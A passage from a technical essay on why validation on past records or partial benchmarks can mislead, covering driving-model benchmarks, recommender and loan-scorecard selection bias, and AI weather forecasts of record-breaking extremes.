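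In failed turns, the first bad plan typically came when the car was 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human's path, and cars were often farther from the path than that during successful turns. This differs a little from the usual account, in which a model fails because it has reached situations unlike anything in its training. The rotations caused failures in only a fifth to a third of turns, and on different sides for different models, so they don't reveal a single mechanism. They do show that an error too small to look unusual can make a turn fail.

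### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), to address compounding errors. A policy first learns from the expert's recordings. It then acts, and the expert labels every situation the policy reaches with the correct action. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the policy and repeats. The developer keeps whichever policy does best in the situations it reaches itself, so DAgger changes the validation as well as the training data.

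Gao and colleagues applied this method to the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that was not built for turns at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded driving and then in AlpaSim, where a program with access to the map labelled each position with a path back to the lane.

| Simulator | Turns passed before retraining (%) | Turns passed after both stages (%) |
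|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 19 | 76 |
| Odyssey | 11 | 56 |
| HUGSIM | 3 | 47 |

DAgger accounts for only part of the improvement. On AlpaSim, the recorded driving alone raised the pass rate from 19% to 51%. The second stage also added rules for choosing the car's speed, but removing them made no clear difference to the turns. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator.

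An older remedy is to push the car off course deliberately and train the model to return. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, ChauffeurNet, which was trained with artificial disturbances. When Gao and colleagues added this kind of training, their model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without it. But it passed no more ordinary turns in any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower. Anyone who validated the two versions only on recovery from artificial pushes would have chosen the wrong one.

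The retrained model produced successful plans on 84% of the NAVSIM turns, a lower share than any of the four released models, yet it passed the most turns on Odyssey. Much of its Odyssey lead came from reaching junctions that other models never got to, which makes the reversal less clear. On the 46 Odyssey turns that every model reached, it passed 47% and garage passed 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

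### Where open-loop scores agree with driving

The best evidence for newer open-loop scores is a comparison of NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in a game-like simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between published scores on the two benchmarks for eight methods. The older distance measure had no significant correlation with Bench2Drive scores across seven methods. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score.

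Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from the three weakest methods, which ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the correlation falls to 0.60, which is weak evidence with so few methods. NAVSIM's winner, DriveSuprim, scored 83.0 on Bench2Drive, while SparseDriveV2, second on NAVSIM, scored 89.2. A developer choosing by NAVSIM would have lost about six points on Bench2Drive, though repeated runs of one model can differ by about five.

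The spread of scores also helps reconcile the comparison with LaWanle. NAVSIM scores for the eight methods ranged from 83.4 to 93.5, whereas the four models in LaWanle with version 2 scores were within about three points of each other. An open-loop score can separate poor models from good ones but still be little help in choosing among the best ones.

SafeDrive showed the clearest reversal, coming third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It did best of the eight methods at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but it made less progress than the two leaders. Wang and colleagues conclude that NAVSIM favours cautious planners, which then lose points in closed loop for driving too slowly or running out of time. NAVSIM could plausibly favour caution, since hesitation has little effect over four seconds but can leave a car stuck in traffic over a whole route. However,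 the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores report slow driving separately and relax the time limit, so slow-driving penalties are unlikely to be the main reason for SafeDrive's drop.

Agreement was weaker in *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which tested vision-language models (networks that process both images and text). Scores on open-loop tests of basic scene recognition had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with closed-loop driving performance. The correlation was 0.60 for tests of combining information about a scene and 0.42 for tests of higher-level reasoning.

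Open-loop loss may be a better guide when the candidates are versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by the driverless-car company Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures both fell predictably as a single family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Pretraining loss was similarly most useful for comparing base language models that differed mainly in scale.

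### Gaps in the simulators

A closed-loop score covers more of deployment, but a simulator can introduce its own errors. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, UniAD scored 53.4 and VAD 52.4. Without the substitution, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's was almost unchanged at 52.5. A program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the next route point at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6, nearly as high as a leading model.

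This problem affects the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used to measure real driving ability. UniAD already ranked last of their eight methods, so lowering its score would not change the correlation. Nobody has published corrected scores for the other seven.

Bench2Drive's comfort score had another fault. It counted the seconds in which a car moved smoothly, and a stationary car passes every second. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

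Models with the same overall closed-loop score can also differ in the skill a developer cares about. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46, but garage passed 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68%. Most HUGSIM scenarios contain extra vehicles, some of which are designed to steer into the car, so the score depends mainly on how a model reacts to them.

Which model scored best also depended on the simulator in LaWanle. Developers had trained five of the seven models, including the retrained one, or reported their results on one of the simulators. Each of the five did best on that simulator, with an average pass rate of 64% there and 36% on the other two. Training on similar scenes can't explain every case, because WA-JEPA and DrivoR had never trained on HUGSIM's scenes. Their developers may instead have used HUGSIM scores to decide which version to release.

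## Recommenders and loan scorecards judged on records of past decisions

A recommender chooses which films, products or posts to show each user. A loan scorecard gives each application a score, and the lender approves applicants whose score is good enough. Companies usually compare new versions of either on their own past records first, because live trials are slow and can lose them customers or money. But those records contain outcomes only for the items an earlier system showed or the loans it approved. They don't include whether a user would have clicked on a film the site never showed them, or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

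The old recommender or scorecard determines what the records cover, just as the human driver's path determined what the recordings covered for driving models. The old system is also often one of the candidates being evaluated.

The direction of the error depends largely on how evaluators treat missing outcomes. People who test recommenders usually count an item the user never saw as a miss, which favours new recommenders that resemble the old one. Lenders usually leave rejected applicants out of the test, which favours new scorecards that differ from the old one.

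### Unseen items counted as misses

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, explain that most records of viewing or buying contain no dislikes, only positive entries and missing ones. To test a recommender, an evaluator hides some of each user's positive entries, asks for a list of recommendations and counts how many hidden items appear on it. A missing entry may mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it, and the count does not distinguish between the two.

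Suppose a site has 100 users and two items, a popular one (P) and a niche one (N). The old system chose who saw each item without regard to users' tastes.

| | P | N |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw it | 80 | 10 |
| Share of them who liked it | 40% | 60% |
| Likes in the log | 32 | 6 |
| Likes if all 100 users saw it | 40 | 60 |
| Likes in the log, divided by the share who saw it | 32 / 0.8 = 40 | 6 / 0.1 = 60 |

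A recommender that favours P does better on the log, by 32 likes to 6, even though 50% more users would like N than P. A larger log doesn't help, because 10,000 users with the same habits would produce 3,200 likes for P and 600 for N. Dividing each item's likes by the share of users who were shown it gives the right numbers.

Ignoring everyone who never saw the item also works, leaving 40% against 60%. Both remedies work only because whether users saw an item was unrelated to whether they would like it. If only 30 of the 100 users would like N, and the old system showed it to ten who were especially likely to, the log could still show 6 likes out of 10. Both remedies would then make N look twice as popular as it is.

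The effect reinforces itself because a recommender changes the records that evaluators later use to judge it. Viadeo, a professional social network, recommended skills for users to add to their profiles. In *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems*, de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2014) scored two lists of five skills over 201 days that included two recommendation campaigns. One list held the skills that Viadeo recommended most, and the other held common skills that it did not recommend during the campaigns. The first list's score rose by more than 25% and the second's fell by 33%, although neither list changed. As users added the recommended skills, a skill hidden from a profile for testing became more likely to be on the first list and less likely to be on the second.

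Reweighting the skills to their pre-campaign shares made both scores much steadier. This makes scores from different dates comparable, but it keeps any bias the records had at the start.

In principle, counting unseen items as misses can make a perfect recommender score below a worse one. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian and Ekstrand, 2020) simulated users whose complete tastes were known. It compared a perfect recommender, which returned only items the user would like, with a list of the most popular items. In 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and assumptions, the perfect recommender scored higher in at least 86% of runs on every measure.

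In the combination the researchers considered most realistic, which imitated purchases on the games store Steam, the perfect recommender won only 5% of runs on recall, the share of hidden purchases that appear on the list. It won no runs on a measure that rewards placing the first hit near the top, but it won every run on precision, the share of the list made up of hidden purchases. It probably lost on the first two measures because it filled its list with any games the user would like, while the hidden purchases were mostly popular games.

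### Logs against live tests and fuller records

Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested whether logs can be used to choose the right model for real services. They ran five versions of one recommendation method on each of five services, including a pet store and a video-streaming site, and measured how often users clicked on a recommendation over 18 days. Choosing the version with the best standard recall on the logs identified the one with the most clicks 12.86% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random.

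They then changed the score in two ways. The recommender could use only a user's earlier actions to predict later ones, and each hit was weighted by the item's popularity raised to the power −0.3. A hit on an item one tenth as popular counted about twice as much. The success rate rose to 34.29%, though stronger penalties on popularity did not always help.

The two percentages equal 9 and 24 out of 70 combinations of five services and 14 list lengths, so the evidence comes from only five live comparisons. The exponent of −0.3 was also the best of 21 settings tried on these same services, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

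Ratings of randomly chosen items give a cleaner reference than clicks. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, used two datasets that include such ratings, Yahoo! and Coat. They found that a very small group of items the deployed system had shown very often could reverse comparisons between recommenders that held on the rest of the log. When they grouped the logged ratings by estimated exposure and accounted for the groups, agreement with the rankings based on random items improved by 14% on Yahoo! and 40% on Coat.

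Another way to fill the gap is to ask users about items they have not rated. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) had 51 users of the film site MovieLens judge an average of about 670 films each, mostly recommendations from 22 recommender runs. When the runs were scored on hidden ratings, a list of the most-rated films ranked in the middle of the 22. It ranked near the bottom when they were scored on which films users said they wanted to watch. The participants were film enthusiasts with a median of 849 ratings, compared with 102 in a sample of MovieLens users, and Smucker and Chamani found that this contributed to the difference between the two rankings. The participants also judged films from only a poster and a summary.

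Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used those judgments to check the log's ranking of 97 model configurations. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best log-based design reached only 0.29 when the goal was a list of ten films that users were very interested in, and the best for lists of 100 films reached 0.43. Despite the weak correlation, the best ten-film design still led to a fairly good choice, since the model it ranked first was third best by users' own judgments.

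KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos, includes 1,411 users who watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so hardly any outcomes are missing for them. Ranking models on the ordinary, sparser records mostly reversed the order found on these near-complete ones. Across the designs tested, agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, about four in five pairs of models are in the wrong order. The model that did best on the near-complete records scored almost zero on the sparse ones.

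Exposure may not explain all of this. Parajuli and colleagues treated the share of a video a user watched as a rating, which may have hurt some models on the sparse records. Those records also lacked a usable time order, and the team did not separate the possible causes.

Live tests also have errors. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that live experiments often favour the model already in use, because its past recommendations shaped the data that the new model learns from. A live test also splits users between two algorithms, so one algorithm can get an easier group by chance. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that comparing algorithms on logged data can pick the wrong one less often than a live test, because both are evaluated on the same records and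 some of the errors in their estimates cancel.

### Rejected applicants left out

A lender that validates scorecards only on accepted customers will underestimate defaults, because the applicants it rejected were riskier on average. It will also underestimate how well the old scorecard tells good risks from bad, because that scorecard has already removed most of the applicants it could identify as bad risks, so the remaining scores are closer together. Psychologists, who meet the same problem in hiring, call this *range restriction*.

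Its size follows from a short derivation. Let x be the old score and y an outcome such as the amount repaid, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants. If their correlation is r, the best straight-line prediction of y is rx plus a constant, and the scatter around that line has variance 1 − r². Now suppose the lender accepts people on x alone, and the spread of x among them is u times the full spread. If the relationship is straight and the scatter is the same everywhere, selection changes neither the slope nor the scatter. The line now accounts for a variance of r²u² in y, out of a total of 1 − r² + r²u². The correlation among accepted customers is therefore

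r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, this is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, accepting roughly the top quarter of applicants is enough to halve the spread. (Whether a customer defaults is a yes-or-no outcome, for which the formula is only approximate.)

Suppose a new score is unrelated to the old one and has a correlation of 0.4 with y among all applicants. Selection on the old score leaves the new score's spread unchanged but reduces the total variation in y, so the new score's correlation rises to 0.4 / 0.90, or 0.44. The old score is the better predictor among all applicants, with a correlation of 0.5 against 0.4, but looks much worse among accepted customers, with 0.28 against 0.44. In the extreme case, a lender that never lends to people with a recent bankruptcy has no customers with one, so a new scorecard could ignore bankruptcy without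 doing any worse in validation.

Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, simulated two equally good scorecards, one of which had been used to select the customers on which both were judged. The other looked better, and its apparent lead grew as the cut-off for selection became stricter or the two scores became less alike.

They then used a British bank's loan data to build two scorecards, an "old" one with 6 variables and a "new" one with 15. They had outcomes for 22,000 further loans and imitated a lender by keeping the 80% that scored best on the old scorecard. They measured each scorecard by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one.

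| | Old scorecard (AUC) | New scorecard (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 80% by old score | 0.633 | 0.661 |
| All test loans | 0.681 | 0.676 |

The two models are practically equal on the full data, so a bank that switched would have lost little accuracy, but it would have paid for new software and retraining because of an advantage that appeared only because of how the loans were selected. Both AUCs were also lower on the selected loans, so leaving out rejected applicants can make defaults look rarer and scorecards look weaker than they are.

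### Loans approved at random

To measure these errors in real lending, a lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used those loans as the deployment range in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Their other data came from 39,579 accepted applicants and 18,047 rejected ones. Of the accepted applicants, 39% became bad risks, meaning that they fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

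Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. Testing a scorecard on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the people it approved would be bad risks. Among new applicants, the actual share was about 21%, roughly 15 times the estimate.

One proposed method keeps rejected applicants in the validation set and randomly labels each as defaulting or repaying, using the probability of default that an earlier scorecard predicted. The evaluator computes the performance measure, repeats the process many times with new random labels, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated share of bad risks among approved applicants from 0.036 to 0.013.

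Kozodoi and colleagues mainly tested how accurately the method estimated a scorecard's performance, not how well it ranked competing scorecards. Because the imaginary outcomes come from an earlier scorecard, the method could favour new scorecards that agree with that one, much as a recommender log can favour recommenders that agree with the one that produced it.

*Reject inference* uses guessed outcomes for rejected applicants to train a new scorecard, not just to test it. The crudest version labels every rejected applicant as bad, which is the lending equivalent of counting unseen items as misses. This trains the new scorecard to repeat the old one's rejections. It did worst of the ten approaches compared, with 31% bad risks among the applicants it would have approved. Ignoring rejected applicants gave 24%, and Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, which labelled only a carefully chosen subset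 of them, gave 22%. Only four of the nine methods for correcting the training data did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants.

The study's best-known result is a profit gain of about 8%, which comes from better validation rather than reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues modelled a lender that uses validation results to decide what share of applicants to accept. They assumed an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Under those assumptions, their validation method added $29.27 per loan and their training method added $2.97.

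The $29.27 gain is 8% of the amount lent, not of the profit. That figure also conflicts with the study's statement that the gain was at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. The conclusion that validation mattered more than training holds with either figure, but nobody measured the gain in an actual loan business.

### Dividing by the chance of selection

*Inverse propensity weighting* generalizes the division in the example of P and N. If the old system had a probability p of selecting a case, the case's recorded outcome counts 1/p times. A like from a user who had a one-in-ten chance of seeing the item stands for ten users, nine of whom never saw it. The evaluator has to know or estimate p, and the records must include everything relevant to the outcome that selection depended on.

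Small probabilities make the result noisy. If the old system picked its 10 viewers of N at random, the estimate of 60 likes would typically be off by about 15 in either direction. For P, with 80 viewers, it would be off by 2 or 3. With only one viewer, the estimate for N would be either 0 or 100, and with none there would be no outcome to weight. Jadidinejad and colleagues grouped items by exposure partly to avoid giving a few ratings very large weights, but grouping can't help with an item that nobody saw. Tian and Ekstrand point out that a recommender could do the most good with such items, since users are unlikely to find them otherwise.

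The worst case is a scorecard with a fixed cut-off, where every applicant above the cut-off has p = 1 and every applicant below it has p = 0. All the recorded outcomes get a weight of 1, so the weighted result is the same as the unweighted one. As with a validation set that has no winter days, weighting can't estimate the loss on the uncovered range. It requires every relevant case to have some chance of selection, a condition statisticians call *overlap* or *positivity*.

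Kozodoi and colleagues found that reweighting accepted customers gave no better estimates of scorecard performance overall than ignoring rejected applicants. It helped on the two measures that matter most to lenders, but only slightly on one of them, where the typical error in the share of bad risks fell from 0.036 to 0.032. They note that a reweighted set of accepted customers still contains nobody from groups that the lender always rejects.

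Approving loans at random creates overlap but loses money. Under the loan terms Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, a lender loses about $80 on average on a loan with a 66% chance of default, or about $158,000 on 1,967 such loans. A recommender can get the same information with smaller losses by giving a small share of its slots to random items, though users won't tolerate many of them.

### A new population as well as missing outcomes

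A model often moves to a new population as well. A hospital may adopt a model that another hospital developed, where doctors ordered the relevant test for only some patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, worked out how to estimate the model's average loss in the new hospital before anyone uses it there. With L as the model's loss on a patient, their formula is

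new hospital's loss = average over the first hospital's patients of (q_new / q_old) × (D / p) × L.

Here q_new and q_old are the frequencies of patients with a given set of recorded features in the new and old hospitals. D is 1 if the old hospital recorded a patient's outcome and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability that D is 1 for patients with those features. Suppose patients over 80 make up 30% of patients at the new hospital and 10% at the old one, where doctors tested a fifth of them. Each tested patient over 80 then counts 3 × 5 = 15 times.

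The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of a test and no kind is enormously more common in the new hospital than in the old. It also requires that the recorded features explain who got tested, apart from chance, and that patients with the same features have the same risks in both hospitals. Nobody can check these last two assumptions from the available data.

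Because weights such as 15 are noisy, Ulichney and Coston also train a second model to predict the first model's loss from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, then use the weighted records to correct that model's errors. The combined estimate is less sensitive to small errors in the weights or the second model than weighting alone.

They tested the method on American intensive-care records, with real patient features but simulated outcomes and testing decisions, so that they knew the true loss. The model came from one hospital, and they estimated its loss in three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. Their method had the least bias in all three. A method that corrected only for the new population overestimated the loss, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more strongly on patients' features. A method that corrected only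 for missing tests was accurate when the population stayed the same but biased when it changed.

Their method was not always more accurate than its rivals when the measure of error also included noise. Correcting only for the population did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing tests did about as well at another. In further simulations, an unrecorded factor, such as how ill a patient looks to the doctor, influenced both testing and outcomes. Every method became more biased as that influence grew. These experiments all concern level error in a single model, so they don't show whether the correction helps a hospital choose between two models.

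### Correcting too much

Evaluators can also overcorrect for range restriction. Psychologists who study hiring often test a selection tool on current employees, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants. They can reverse the formula for r′ to estimate the correlation among applicants, but only if they know u, the ratio of the two spreads.

Suppose employees' test scores have a correlation of 0.28 with job performance. If the spread of test scores among employees is half that among applicants, the corrected correlation is 0.5. But if the company hired people by interview, and interview ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with test scores, then even halving the spread of interview ratings would reduce the spread of test scores by only about 10%. The corrected correlation would then be about 0.31, though the formula is only approximate here because the company did not select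 people on the test itself. Assuming a halved spread of test scores in this case would make the test look far more useful than it is.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that many *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of earlier studies, had made such corrections without good grounds. Their revised estimates were often quite different from the old ones, and this changed the apparent ranking of the tools. According to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor of job performance, in place of cognitive ability tests.

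Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected to what they read as advice against correcting studies of current employees, and described settings where range restriction would be substantial. Sackett's team replied the same year, in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, that they favour correction whenever the necessary information is available. They objected to correcting pooled studies that often don't report how the employees were originally hired. They also think the settings Oh and colleagues describe are uncommon.

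The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the typical value of u, which the formula can't determine. Leaving out the correction undervalues the tool if hiring usually depended heavily on it, while a large correction overvalues the tool if hiring mostly depended on other things. If a study kept no record of how its employees got their jobs, more data on their performance won't show which error is larger.

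## AI weather forecasts and record-breaking weather

A weather service sees the outcome of every forecast, unlike a lender, which rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The service's validation can still neglect part of the deployment range, because rare weather has little effect on an error averaged over every place and day.

Physics-based models start from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how it will change. A leading example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are instead neural networks trained mainly on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather in recent decades. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats until it reaches ten days.

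Researchers usually compare weather models by their average squared error over all places and times, or its square root. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 cases of record heat over land in 2020, about one in 1,100 of the temperatures they checked. At that frequency, a model could trail a rival's average squared error on record heat by 1,000 times as much as it led on everything else and still have the lower average overall.

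The way AI models are trained also gives reason to expect them to do badly on records. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38°C or 42°C, with equal chances, and the local record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 40°C, which gives a squared error of 4 either way. A physics-based run that lands on 38°C or 42°C at random forecasts a record half the time, but its average squared error is 8. The AI model therefore has the lower average error, even though it never forecasts a record in this situation.

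A neural network may also fail to extrapolate beyond the weather in its training data, much as a decision tree can't predict beyond the range of its training labels. Like smoothing, this would make forecasts of records too mild. A model that gives probabilities can avoid the smoothing, because it can assign a 50% chance to 42°C, but it could still extrapolate poorly.

### The global test on records

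Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind in 2020, and repeated the test for 2018 without FuXi. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time.

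The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts of the records that did occur were too mild. The shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the predictions had a soft cap near the local training maximum. HRES showed much less of this. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events.

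### Scoring only the days with an event

The main comparison used only cases in which a record fell, so it was itself a partial validation. Its bias is easiest to see with probabilities. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens on 10 of 100 days.

| Forecast | Brier score, all 100 days | Brier score, 10 event days |
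|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100% every day | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50% on 16 days, including 8 event days, and 2% on the rest | 0.06 | 0.39 |

A forecaster who always warns gets a perfect score on the event days, because all 90 false alarms fall on days the test leaves out. This forecaster outscores even the third, who has real skill. Ten thousand days with the same share of events would give the same scores.

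In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed the same effect with forecasts of a quantity. They simulated a perfect forecaster, who predicted the true average of the possible outcomes, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

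Testing a forecast only on extreme outcomes can also make it appear to have a soft cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), one of two October 2026 replies to the global test, proved that even an ideal forecast of the average will look too low on such outcomes. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A forecast of 38°C is then too low by an average of 3.1°C when the temperature passes 40°C, 4.7°C when it passes 42°C, and 6.6°C when it passes 44°C. The forecast is the same in each case, so the growing shortfall comes entirely from the choice of days.

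Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added other checks. HRES also had a lower error than GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, and it did better on a test that counted false alarms as well as misses. But Zhang later co-wrote a paper that limits the original conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models for 2022 and found that HRES did better on records only when they scored observed records alone. The table shows HRES and Aurora, which was generally the best of the AI models.

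| Record | Model | Records missed (%) | False alarms among forecast records (%) | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47 | 65 | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73 | 29 | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49 | 46 | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65 | 22 | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62 | 62 | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90 | 36 | 0.15 |

The AI models were well ahead at longer lead times on a squared-error score that includes false alarms. However, this score penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the outcome is one degree above it, the penalty is 1, but if the two are swapped, the penalty is 3. Biegert and colleagues therefore caution that the score favours models trained on squared error, and that it may not suit people for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm.

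Correcting each model's systematic errors before scoring makes the comparison fairer. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same method to convert every model's single forecast into probabilities, based on past pairs of forecasts and outcomes. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record levels. The team fitted the probabilities to the same data they scored, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a weather service could have used it.

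But the bias from scoring only records can't explain all of HRES's lead. In the example with 38°C and 42°C, the random physics-based run still has an average squared error of 8 on the 42°C days, against 4 for the forecast of 40°C. So a model can't win on record days just by varying more. It has to lean towards extremes or have better information about when they will come. HRES did forecast too many heat records, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records. Its lead on cold and wind suggests either that it had better information or that the AI forecasts were even flatter than an ideal average.

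### Forecasts that give probabilities

Weather services produce probabilities by running a model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If 10 of 50 runs predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and both October replies compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble instead of HRES, which is a single run.

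Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They scored every case, whether or not a record was broken. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble, as many weather services do, lowered its score by only 14%.

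The AI ensembles also missed fewer records outright. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. The corrected physics-based ensemble did just as well, at 9% to 16%, but it predicted about 40% more records than occurred. A count of missed records ignores false alarms, so it has the same bias as any other score calculated only on record days.

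Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind, two to ten days ahead, again in 2022. Their main score combines the Brier scores for every threshold beyond the local record, so it also reflects how far the weather exceeded the record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble by 18% to 34% on heat and 34% to 41% on cold. Ten days ahead, they beat it by 2% to 10% on heat and 9% to 17% on cold. Three of the four also beat it on wind at every lead time tested, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble on wind at two days.

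A model can score better over all cases without better predicting the records that were actually broken. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat two days ahead came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to events that didn't happen. For the other three models, the share was 54% to 58%. Avoiding false alarms is part of good forecasting, but readers need to see the contributions from cases with and without records separately to know whether AI models predict the worst heatwaves better.

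The AI ensembles' lead on heat grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures at least two local standard deviations beyond the record. The standard deviation measures how much each month's highest temperature varies from year to year. Only 28 combinations of place and time were that extreme, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such events about eight times as often as they occurred, but three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one on the 28 cases themselves. For cold that far beyond the record, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the events that occurred.

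### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. One reconstruction, ERA5, uses an older, coarser version of ECMWF's physics-based model. Another, the HRES analysis, uses a newer, finer version and is the estimate from which HRES starts each forecast. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

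Models tend to score better against the reconstruction they were trained on or start their forecasts from. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which is common practice. They also scored HRES and versions of the AI models adapted for daily forecasting against the HRES analysis, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, using both references for every model. The table gives the typical error of two-day-ahead forecasts for the same set of heat records, taken from ERA5.

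| Model | Error against ERA5 (°C) | Error against the HRES analysis (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

On temperature records, HRES was either clearly the worst model or clearly the best, depending on the reference. Its errors over all temperatures changed in the same way, so the reversal has little to do with records. On observed wind records, HRES had the lowest error regardless of the reference.

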